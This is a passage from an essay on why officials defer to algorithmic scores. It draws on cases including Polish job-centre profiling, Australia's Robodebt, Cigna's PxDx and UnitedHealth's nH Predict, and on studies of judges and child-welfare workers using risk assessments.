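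Weizenbaum's argument concerns who may decide, whereas Nguyen's concerns how the person deciding comes to stop thinking. Suppose a court let software decide by itself whom to jail and whom to release, and the software considered people's jobs and children and made fewer mistakes than any judge. Nguyen's theory would supply no objection, because nobody in that court would be inquiring and so nobody could stop too soon. Weizenbaum would still object just as strongly. Now suppose a judge signs every order but looks only at the score. Weizenbaum's principle forbids handing the choice to a machine, which this judge has not formally done.

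Experiments could show that Nguyen is wrong about how people use the feeling of clarity, but they could not refute Weizenbaum, whose argument relies on a moral premise. People who care mainly about how many defendants are wrongly jailed can reject that premise. Question substitution needs a user who still has the decision to make, so Nguyen's theory is more useful for explaining it.

### Stopping at good enough

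The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave a reason to think that stopping a search early is often sensible. In a 1956 paper, he described *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that meets a minimum standard instead of searching for the best. A family selling a house may accept the first offer above £200,000 because waiting takes time and may not bring a better one.

Nguyen writes in a footnote that satisficing works when people have set the minimum beforehand, but that many inquiries are open-ended and have none. That is true, though a judge could easily set a minimum. A judge who decides to release anybody below 10 per cent without further reading has narrowed the question on purpose and gained time for the harder cases.

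Some arithmetic helps to separate good stopping from bad. Let *q* be the chance that reading further would change the decision, *G* how much better the new decision would be, and *c* the cost of reading. It is worth going on when

*q* × *G* > *c*.

Suppose the next page of the file takes two minutes to read, and the judge would spend an hour of court time to avoid jailing someone wrongly. If one such page in ten prevents a wrongful jailing, reading it is worth six minutes on average, so the judge should read it. If only one in a hundred does, reading it is worth 36 seconds, and the judge should stop, even though stopping will occasionally be a mistake.

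On this view, Simon's point and Nguyen's are compatible. A clear score may lower the judge's estimate of *q* without changing *q* itself, and the judge will then stop too soon by his or her own valuation of *G* and *c*. But a score can also lower *q* itself. If a defendant's risk of missing court is 1 per cent, and nothing else counts in favour of jail, then learning that he has two children can only strengthen the case for release, so the matter is already settled. At 20 per cent, the same fact might decide whether he is released. A judge who sees the same display and feels the same clarity may therefore have good reason to stop in one case but not in another.

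### Numbers that restrain officials

Another defence is that institutions remove context for good reason. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview in Triple Canopy, Porter warns against idealising a welfare system in which a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. Those officials may respond most to the suffering of people near them, and the system will be especially bad for anyone they see as different, even if nobody means harm. Following rules, he says, "enforces a kind of equality".

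Bail has the same problem. The judge can weigh the worker's children only if somebody mentions them, and a well-prepared lawyer will mention more such facts in the defendant's favour. A judge may also find it easier to imagine the troubles of a family like their own. Anything the score leaves out gives the judge room for mercy, but also for favouritism. Nguyen accepts that bureaucracies need regular methods to be fair, and in *The Score* he treats transparency and trust in experts as goods that people have to trade off. Porter himself thinks that rules can leave some room for professional discretion.

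This is a strong argument for having rules, but people can follow a rule without believing that it answers the whole question. A tax inspector can apply the code exactly and still know that it treats some people harshly. And a score that a judge may ignore restrains favouritism only weakly, since the judge can follow it for strangers and find reasons to depart from it for people who seem familiar.

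### Evidence of stopping too soon

Nguyen gives a way to tell captured users from sensible ones. Someone who wants to feel better in her body may chase a daily step count for months without questioning it. If she then asks whether she feels better, and gives up the count if she doesn't, she has kept control of it. By the same standard, a court uses scores well if it sometimes checks whether they help it do what it wants, and changes how it uses them when they don't.

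The matching test for a single decision is whether the judge, after reading the skipped pages, would change the court order and agree that the pages were worth the time. This test uses the judge's own values, so an outsider does not have to say how much liberty should count.

None of the evidence that Nguyen cites shows whether a clear answer makes people stop inquiring. The experiments on fonts and familiarity measured what people believed, not when they stopped looking, and the historical studies cannot separate the effect of clarity from that of a heavy workload. Green and Chen's participants had nothing further to look up, so their behavior cannot show whether a clear answer would have stopped them from looking.

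Researchers could test Nguyen's claim by giving judges a file of several pages, with the same risk estimate either displayed prominently or placed within a paragraph. They would record how much the judges read before deciding, ask how well they felt they understood the case, and then show them the rest of the file. If the prominent score made judges read less, feel surer that they understood the case and reverse their decisions more often after seeing the rest, that would be good evidence for the claim. If they read less but reversed their decisions no more often, the score would merely have saved them time. If they read less without feeling surer, there would have to be another explanation, perhaps tiredness or fear of blame. Some judges might change their decisions simply because a researcher had told them to look again, so another group would need to see extra pages that contained nothing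 important.

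## How organisations come to treat the output as the decision

A judge can know exactly what a score leaves out and still sign the recommended order. Suppose the court allows four minutes for each hearing, the order form arrives with the software's recommendation filled in, and a judge who changes it has to write a memorandum. Each month the court also circulates a list of how many cases every judge has finished. Nobody has told the judge to ignore the warehouse worker's children, but the judge doesn't have time to ask about them, and changing the order because of the answer would take even longer.

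That court puts four pressures on its judges: too little time per case, a default that takes effort to change, blame for departing from the system, and a target for the number of cases closed. Unlike attribute substitution, these pressures work even on judges who understand the score. They also work on judges who dislike the numbers, so they don't require value capture.

They also change the incentive to stop reading, because in an organisation the employee does the extra work and somebody else usually receives most of the benefit. The judge gives up a lunch break to write the memorandum, and the warehouse worker gains six weeks of freedom. If the court gives no credit for memoranda, a conscientious judge will still write some, but probably fewer than the defendants' interests would justify.

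### Job centres in Poland

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered answers to sixteen questions, and the software added eight facts already on file, such as age, sex and length of unemployment. It then scored each person on "distance from labour market" and "job readiness". People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. People in the third profile, roughly one in three of the total, lost access to almost all the regular programmes and could not appeal.

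The software's profiles were only advisory, and counsellors could change any they thought were wrong. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that counsellors did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. Almost half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how.

The counsellors' working conditions help to explain the figure. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. One understaffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each. Ministry records for December 2014 show an average interview of 5.2 minutes, or about twenty seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less.

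A counsellor could accept the profile without doing anything further, but to change it they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. In the office with seven-minute interviews, a justification that took five minutes to write would have used up most of the next person's appointment. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the scheme, gives lack of time as the main reason counsellors made so few changes, and adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision.

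Counsellors rarely overrode the profiles, but staff opinion suggests this was not because the profiles were good. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors were reluctant to override the results even though they were critical of the algorithm. The paper attributes this reluctance partly to policy and to how the offices were run.

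They also found that staff worked around the software without openly correcting it. The earlier study describes how this could happen when homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers to a question about what made it hard for the person to take up work. For a homeless man, one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if she thought employers were rejecting him for lack of an address, or poor "self-presentation" if the trouble was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure he ended up in the third profile whatever his answers scored. The override rate therefore understates how much counsellors influenced the results. But anyone reading the file, such as an auditor, would learn only that the man faced too much competition, not that he needed somewhere to live.

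The profile the software assigned also affected how much anyone asked about a person afterwards. Some people in the third profile saw a counsellor only twice a year, while those in the second might come in every week. One counsellor called it a big plus that she did not have to take care of the third group. She said it didn't matter whether someone in that group was ill or didn't want a job, but the difference matters a great deal in deciding what help to offer.

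The reform also rewarded job centres for their employment figures with extra money that managers could share among staff as bonuses. The law reserved some programmes for people in the second profile but let people from the first, who needed the least help, use them in exceptional cases. One manager told employees to use this exception for motivated people because they would raise the office's success rate, and called this "picking raisins". The manager was right that the budget could not help everyone, but the practice selected people for how likely they were to count as successes instead of whether the programme would help them. Because a success rate also counts people who would have found work without the training, the office could improve its figures while doing little for employment.

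The Polish evidence cannot show how much each pressure contributed, because counsellors faced all of them together and nobody compared offices that logged changes with offices that did not. It still helps correct explanations that consider only the user's thinking. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that earlier research on human oversight concentrated on the limits of people's thinking, and uses the Polish case to identify four other kinds of influence: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

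Poland's state auditors found profiling ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. The Constitutional Court then ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government chose to abolish the tool by December 2019.

### Robodebt

Polish counsellors met the person before accepting the profile, but the Australian government automated a similar step for hundreds of thousands of people and left them to find the mistake themselves. The scheme, known as Robodebt, began in 2015 and was meant to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme's method of assessing income was inaccurate and unlawful.

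Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so the legal question was whether someone had earned more in a particular fortnight on benefits than they reported. The tax office's records often gave only a total for a longer period. The system divided that total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

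Suppose Leanne packs fruit from July to December. She earns A$1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then spends the remaining 13 on benefits, when she earns nothing and truthfully reports no income. Her income for the year is A$15,600, which averages A$600 a fortnight. The system therefore counts A$600 of undeclared income for each fortnight on benefits, or A$7,800 in all. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight. Her calculated overpayment is then A$250 a fortnight and her calculated debt is A$3,250, although she owes nothing.

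The error is easy to state exactly. Let *r*(*y*) be the amount by which an income of *y* reduces the benefit for a fortnight, and let *d* be the income the person declared. The true overpayment for a fortnight is

*r*(*y*) − *r*(*d*),

where *y* is what the person earned in that fortnight. The system used the average for the year in place of *y*. The two calculations agree if somebody earns the same amount all year. But people often claim benefits for part of a year precisely because they have lost their income, and for them the average is likely to be wrong.

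Suppose that Karl earns A$600 in every fortnight of the year, claims benefits for 13 of them and reports no income. His annual income is also A$15,600, and he really does owe A$3,250. Nobody could tell his case from Leanne's using the annual figure, and more accurate tax records would not help, because both totals are already correct. Robodebt therefore meets the earlier test for question substitution, since perfect data would not have removed the error.

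The same comparison had been useful when officials treated it as a reason to ask questions. They had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to extracts from the report in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). A compliance officer would contact the person, examine the file and, if necessary, use legal powers to get information from the employer. One call to the packing shed would have cleared Leanne. Officials did sometimes average income, but LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, quotes the commission's finding that they did this "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and with other information that gave some assurance that the result was reliable.

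Robodebt was to cover more than 850,000 possible overpayments, which would have taken over forty years to process at the old rate. It saved time by treating the tax figure as correct unless somebody disproved it. According to the report's list of changes, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the department could now raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. Recipients had to supply details to contradict the figure, or face the debt and possibly an automatic 10 per cent penalty. For Leanne, the penalty would bring the bill to A$3,575. To avoid paying it, she might have to find payslips from several years earlier, perhaps from a firm that had since closed.

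A default of this kind also makes its mistakes hard to see. If Leanne pays because she cannot find the payslips or is too frightened to argue, the department's accounts will show A$3,575 recovered, just as they would if Karl had paid. Managers who looked at the money coming in would think the scheme was working.

Many people could see that it didn't. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director, objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the scheme, which was still a proposal. Other public servants told the commission that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service. One employee of Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, testified that he and his colleagues noticed early on that the calculations relied on invalid assumptions. Managers told them that their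 job was to carry out the policy, not to question it. He also described an office spreadsheet that ranked compliance officers by volume, so an officer who spent the morning tracing Leanne's payslips would have dropped in the ranking.

A contributor to Austaxpolicy who wrote about income averaging in 2017 recalls thinking at the time that Centrelink couldn't possibly have used it. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that ministers dismissed or ignored warnings from victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers for almost five years. The government was describing its political opponents, but the commission's own account of ignored advice supports much of what it said.

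Pressure on junior staff only partly explains why the scheme lasted so long. The government expected it to recover more than A$1 billion, so anyone who admitted the error would also have had to explain a budget shortfall. A clerk may drift into treating an average as a debt, but the scheme also involved deliberate deceit. In March 2026, Australia's anti-corruption commission concluded that two of the six people it had investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it made no finding of corrupt conduct against the other four (NACC, 2026). One of the two had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet and were responsible for asking whether an average was a debt.

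The averaging ended only when a recipient, Deanna Amato, took a test case to the Federal Court, which found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade magazine. The Prime Minister's statement puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. The inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

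Not all of the A$1.73 billion reached the government. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the first class action settlement, in 2020, was worth over A$1.2 billion. Only A$112 million of that was compensation, and the rest concerned the unlawful debts and demands. The claimants went back to court after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, and the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in a settlement that a court approved in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above what the scheme claimed from recipients.

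In September 2026 the government was preparing a law to exempt robodebt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the exemption, a lump sum for a false debt might have reduced the recipient's benefits. The company that financed the class action has also gone to an appeals court over its payout, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

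### Bulk denials at Cigna

American health insurers refuse claims for care they consider medically unnecessary. The question is whether the patient needs the care, and answering it usually means reading the patient's records. In many states, insurance rules require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

*How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, reviewed some claims. Its system, PxDx, compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for that diagnosis, and flagged any mismatch. Former employees said that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the files.

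A woman might see her doctor about exhaustion, and the doctor might order a vitamin test because an old stomach operation left her unable to absorb food properly. The diagnosis on the insurance claim is "fatigue". If the insurer's list does not include that test for fatigue, the software correctly applies its rule and flags the claim. The operation that justifies the test is in her medical records, but the insurer's doctor never opens them.

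The internal documents that the journalists saw show that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Even five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. At that speed, doctors satisfy a requirement for review by signing, without reviewing the patient's case.

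These are journalists' findings from company documents and interviews, and no court has ruled on them. Cigna says PxDx checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures so that it can pay doctors faster, and that nobody goes without care because the check happens after treatment. The timing matters because a surprise bill is a lesser harm than a missed operation, but a patient who has to pay for one test may decline the next. Checking codes, as Cigna describes it, is also narrower than judging whether the patient needed the test.

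Checking codes by computer is sensible. An insurer hardly needs a doctor to spot the error in a claim for a pregnancy test on an elderly man. It could pay every claim that matched its list and pass the mismatches to someone with time to read the file. At Cigna, the check became the decision because a mismatch led to a refusal, which stood unless the patient complained. Former employees told Rucker and colleagues that Cigna knew many patients would pay such bills rather than appeal.

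A committee of the House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents in May 2023. According to ProPublica, its chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of public insurance for older Americans, appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Those refusals came from a different process, so the 80 per cent figure does not measure how often PxDx was wrong.

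### Forecasting the length of care

Cigna's software dealt mainly with small bills. nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, concerns how long elderly patients can stay in rehabilitation after leaving hospital. It compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and forecasts how many days of care the patient will need.

Such a forecast could help a family plan for someone's return home. But suppose five similar patients stayed for 12, 15, 17, 21 and 35 days, an average of 20. If an insurer stops paying on day 20, it is using an accurate average as a limit that two of those patients would have exceeded. To find out whether the current patient needs a longer stay, somebody has to ask whether she can climb the stairs at home and whether anyone there can help her.

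UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide for caregivers and does not make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Whether this is true in practice depends largely on how free staff were to disagree with the forecast. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and staff who missed the target risked discipline.

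If the 1 per cent target applied to each patient, an employee could depart from a 20-day forecast by less than five hours. If it applied to the average across fifty such patients, the margin would total ten days. An employee could give all ten to one patient, but any further extension would require shortening another patient's stay. In either case, employees who thought a forecast was wrong for a patient had a personal reason to keep quiet, because they could be disciplined for departing from it. That threat makes it hard to describe the forecast as mere guidance, though the documents alone do not show how often managers carried it out.

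The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. He had broken his leg and ankle the year before, and the company paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. The family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Their lawsuit alleges that an algorithm determined when the company stopped paying. It also alleges that the company knew that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed such denials, and that those who did won about 90 per cent of the time.

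The first figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, but many people have repeated it as a "90 per cent error rate". On the complaint's numbers, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed, and nobody would review the other 9,980 denials. People with the strongest cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower. But an insurer cannot treat the lack of an appeal as evidence that a denial was right, because some people will have been too ill to fill in a form.

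Wrongful refusals seem to be common with or without the algorithm, so successful appeals also do not show that it was at fault. Federal investigators who examined denials of care in nursing facilities found that about 95 per cent of patients' appeals ended in approval, compared with 97 per cent for requests that naviHealth had processed. A forecast may add a quick and respectable reason for refusing.

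In February 2025 the judge in the UnitedHealth lawsuit let the claims for breach of contract continue, ruling that federal law did not bar the argument that the company had broken its own promises about how it would decide on cover. In March 2026 another judge ordered the company to disclose how it had built nH Predict, whether it had meant the tool to replace doctors, and what savings it had expected from buying naviHealth. By that summer the two sides were preparing to argue over whether the case could become a class action, and no court had decided whether the allegations were true. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action, and Cigna is fighting a separate case over PxDx.

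The Lokken case may eventually establish what UnitedHealth intended. To determine who was really making the decisions, a court would also need to know how often staff who disagreed with a forecast got the patient a longer stay (the equivalent of the Polish figure of 0.58 per cent), and what happened to those staff afterwards.

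## What judges and child welfare workers do with scores in practice

Judges can ignore a risk score, and often do. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large American city where bail judges went against 54 per cent of the software's recommendations to detain. A judge can reject a recommendation without thinking about the wider question, so these decisions don't necessarily show that professionals keep it in mind better than the online workers in Green and Chen's experiment did.

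### What an override can show

Suppose software recommends detaining the warehouse worker, but three judges would release him. The first thinks the risk estimate of 20 per cent is too high, because he missed his last hearing while he was in hospital. The second accepts the estimate but would release anybody with that risk, because the county's threshold seems too strict. The third accepts the estimate and usually agrees with the threshold, but would release him because his children would have nobody to look after them. The court's database would record all three decisions as identical overrides.

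Only the second and third judges relied on something outside the prediction. The first judge would have had no reason to release him if the score had been certain to be right, so one can distinguish that judge from the other two by asking whether each would still have released him in that case.

An override that passes this test was made for a reason outside what the score predicts, but that reason may still be a bad one. A judge could pass by releasing a man because they both support the same football team, or by jailing him because of his race. To show that the judge was still considering whether the man should go home, the reason must also be relevant to that question.

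Agreement with the software is just as hard to interpret. A judge who thinks carefully about the children and still orders detention leaves the same record as one who reads only the score. Researchers therefore learn little from override rates alone, and have to look for patterns in which defendants get overrides, or ask the judges.

### A randomized trial in Dane County

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues report what they describe as the first real-world field experiment of this kind, run in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge there chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return. In a random selection of cases, the judge received a recommendation and scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool based on nine factors. In the other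 cases, the judge decided without them.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, summarises a trial covering 1,891 cases. When the judge had the recommendation, the decision matched it 70 per cent of the time. But seeing it made no significant difference to how often the judge released people who went on to reoffend, or required cash bail from people who would not have reoffended. This was true for both sexes and across racial groups.

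A judge who never saw the recommendation would also have matched it in many cases, because judges and the tool both consider the charge and the criminal record. The 70 per cent figure therefore does not measure the tool's influence.

A later analysis of the trial gives some evidence that the judge was right not to follow every recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's unaided decisions with the tool's recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the recommendations were wrong more often than the judge's decisions and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people. This comparison treats a decision as right if the defendant's later behaviour justified it, so it cannot show whether the judge considered a defendant's job or children.

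The design may also have hidden an effect of the scores. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part and saw scores only in even-numbered cases. A judge who gets scores for only half the cases may prefer to ignore them and treat all cases alike.

In one version of their model, a judge starts following recommendations only once the share of cases that come with a score exceeds some threshold, say 60 per cent. In a trial that provides scores for half the cases, the judge never uses them, and the researchers correctly report no effect. If the county then provides a score for every case, the judge begins to follow all of them. The trial would have measured the effect of scoring half the cases, but the county wanted to know the effect of scoring every case.

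Raji and Liu also raise the opposite possibility, that a judge learns patterns from the scores and applies them to cases without scores. Decisions would then change in both halves of the trial, and comparing the halves would understate the effect. They used the Dane County data to simulate how such behaviour could change the results, but the simulation does not show that the judge behaved in either way. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomized trial of the same tool, in Utah, to develop a method for evaluating and improving it.

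### Youth and blame in Virginia

The clearest sign that judges consider more than risk comes from sentencing, where the law recognises aims other than preventing crime. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines. The guidelines recommended against jail or prison for people convicted of nonviolent felonies who had low scores, and allowed longer sentences for sex offenders who had high scores. Judges could disregard the advice in both cases.

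In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people just below a cut-off with people just above it. The two groups were almost equally risky, but judges received different advice about them. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for a recommendation to avoid incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The advice therefore affected sentencing, although judges followed fewer than half of these lenient recommendations.

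Judges were especially likely to be lenient with young defendants who had high scores. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, and most risk tools give it a lot of weight. But courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. A judge could be certain that a 19-year-old will steal again and still think he deserves less prison than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. Leniency for that reason passes the test, and a sentence is supposed to take blame into account.

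The scores still led to harsher treatment of young defendants. Relative to older defendants, they became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated after Virginia adopted the scores, and their sentences became 12 per cent longer. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that these increases would have been 15 points and 53 per cent if judges had fully followed the tool's advice, so judges moved about a quarter of the way from their old practice to that advice. We cannot tell from the records whether the scores changed these judges' estimates of risk or how much weight they gave to risk.

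They also do not show why a particular judge was lenient. Stevenson and Doleac infer the reason from a pattern and a legal tradition that fit each other well. But a judge who released a 19-year-old because the defendant seemed likely to grow out of crime would be disputing the prediction, and that override would fail the test.

In the courts where scores had the most influence, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. That difference in leniency can't be explained by predictions of reoffending or justified by any acceptable view of sentencing.

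Sentences for sex offenders fell overall, even though the scores could only authorise longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political cover. Judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. If a judge already thought a man deserved a shorter sentence but feared public criticism, a low score may have made it safe to act on that view. In that case, the score would have helped the judge answer the wider question. Stevenson and Doleac did not test this hypothesis directly.

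For nonviolent offenders, the overall incarceration rate stayed the same, because harsher treatment of people with high scores offset milder treatment of people with low ones. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

### Bail judges who may consider only risk

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law limits judges to a question nearly as narrow as the one the software is built to answer. Judges must release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests, and may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on those risks. A judge could not lawfully release the warehouse worker for his children's sake unless having children also made him more likely to return to court.

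Lawmakers have already done most of the narrowing of the question, so this setting tells us little about whether judges substitute one question for another, but it can show how well they predict. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges saw two risk scores, each from 1 to 6, and the software recommended detention when the score for new criminal activity was 6. The release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at that threshold. Judges overrode 18 per cent of recommendations overall and 12 per cent of recommendations to release.

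The researchers compared each judge with the software at the same release rate, to separate judges who disagreed with the predictions from those who merely wanted to release more or fewer people. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, the researchers estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. A judge like the second one in the example, who accepts the predictions but prefers a different threshold, would do exactly as well as the software, so any difference must come from choosing different people to release.

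By this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the software, and the published version of the study has the same figure. About 69 per cent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. On average, judges' choices raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

Most of these overrides were probably mistaken predictions, not attempts to serve another aim, such as sparing young people from jail. Judges with that aim would release young defendants despite their high risk, so they would do badly overall but well when young and old defendants were examined separately. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the software within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74 per cent of judges did worse. They did not check whether defendants had children or a job, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi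 report that the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues did check employment and marital status, and that its estimated gains held up.

Judges may even have jailed people who were safer than those they released. They released 83 per cent of defendants, of whom 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everyone. For every thousand defendants, that means about 132 cases of misconduct among 830 people released, compared with 147 among all thousand. The court jailed 170 people to prevent roughly 15 cases of misconduct. (The estimate of 14.7 per cent has a standard error of one point, or ten people in a thousand, so the 15 is very approximate.)

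Even under a law this narrow, judges have to make a value judgement. On these figures, detaining someone before trial makes sense only if a case of misconduct is more than eleven times as bad as the detention.

The court's procedure gave judges little chance to ask about anything else. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers, and then announced the decision over a video link in a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The report included the scores, the charges and the defendant's address, but nothing about his finances. Defendants typically have to pay 10 per cent of their bail to go home, so a judge could set bail at $5,000 without knowing whether the defendant had $500, and therefore whether the order would release him or jail him.

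The 10 per cent of judges who did better than the software seem to have looked beyond the risk score. When asked what mattered in setting cash bail, they gave more importance than the other judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race. For defendants with similar risk scores, they were 9.9 percentage points less likely than the other judges to set cash bail, 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, such as treatment, and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision.

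Angelova and colleagues interpret the difference between the two groups as skill at predicting misconduct. But these judges may also have changed what they were predicting. If a judge sends a man with a drug problem to treatment and he then comes to court, the judge's results look better even if no one could have predicted his return. The judge would have asked what might help this man return, a wider question than whether he will. The study did not randomly assign conditions such as treatment, so it cannot show how much they contributed.

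Less successful judges were also more easily swayed by events unrelated to the defendant. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release unrelated defendants over the next four shifts, while the better judges showed no such change. A defendant who appeared during those shifts could have been jailed against the software's advice because of a stranger's crime, and the database would have recorded the decision as human discretion.

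### What judges told an interviewer

Statistics about overrides don't show what judges were thinking. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large criminal courts across the United States. They made up 44 per cent of the judges handling pretrial hearings in those courts, a high proportion for a group that seldom agrees to take part in research. Esthappan also spent 50 hours observing one of the courts.

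The judges used the scores selectively. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said that he looked for the reasons behind a high score to see if he agreed with it. He also said that scores were most useful when he was in a hurry and had not prepared. He would open the file, go straight to the number and have "one less thing" to worry about. Nguyen's theory predicts this behaviour, but Judge Brown attributed it to lack of time and said nothing to suggest that the number made him feel he understood the defendant.

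The judges most often reported using discretion when they thought a score overstated or understated the risk. Judge Garcia rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. Several judges worried that a tool gave too much weight to unemployment or a lack of schooling. These objections are about the accuracy of the prediction, so a judge who had no others would not object to a perfectly accurate score.

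Esthappan watched another case in the same judge's courtroom that is harder to classify. The defendant had a low score, but the charge involved a gun with an oversized magazine. Judge Garcia interrupted the defence lawyer and ordered detention. She may have thought the weapon made another arrest more likely, which would again be a dispute about the score. She may also have thought that any further crime he committed would be much worse than a typical one. That second reason would pass the test, because these scores estimate how likely an arrest is, not how much harm the crime would do.

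Judges also used scores to defend decisions they had reached in other ways. In the court Esthappan observed, most hearings began with a statement that the decisions were "guided by a statistically validated risk assessment". Judges cited the score when it suited their decision, and otherwise said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief moral assessment of the case. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited a score to justify releasing someone the victim wanted in jail. Because the score comes in only after the decision, a judge who uses it this way may have considered the whole question or hardly any of it.

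Esthappan concludes that scores help judges justify punitive decisions. The interviews only partly support this, because Judge Hall used a score to justify release and Judge Garcia rejected one to be lenient. Esthappan also acknowledges that the study relies on what judges say about themselves and did not systematically measure how scores affect decisions.

Some judges kept the wider question in mind but could not act on it. Judge Davis wanted to address the problems that brought people to court, but her county had no mental health clinic and nowhere to send homeless people. She told herself that her job was to "call balls and strikes", like a baseball umpire. A judge in her position may come to ask only about risk because the answers to other questions would not change what the court can do.

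### Screening calls in Allegheny County

When someone calls a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report possible child abuse or neglect, a child welfare worker has to decide whether the county should investigate the family. An investigation may protect a child, but it also brings a stranger into the home to question the parents. Since 2016 the county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to calculate a score from 1 to 20. The score mainly reflects the likelihood that the county will remove the child from home within the next two years. The county investigates the highest-scoring reports unless a supervisor approves an exception.

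For a time, a software fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether workers simply obeyed the tool. They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers had done. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

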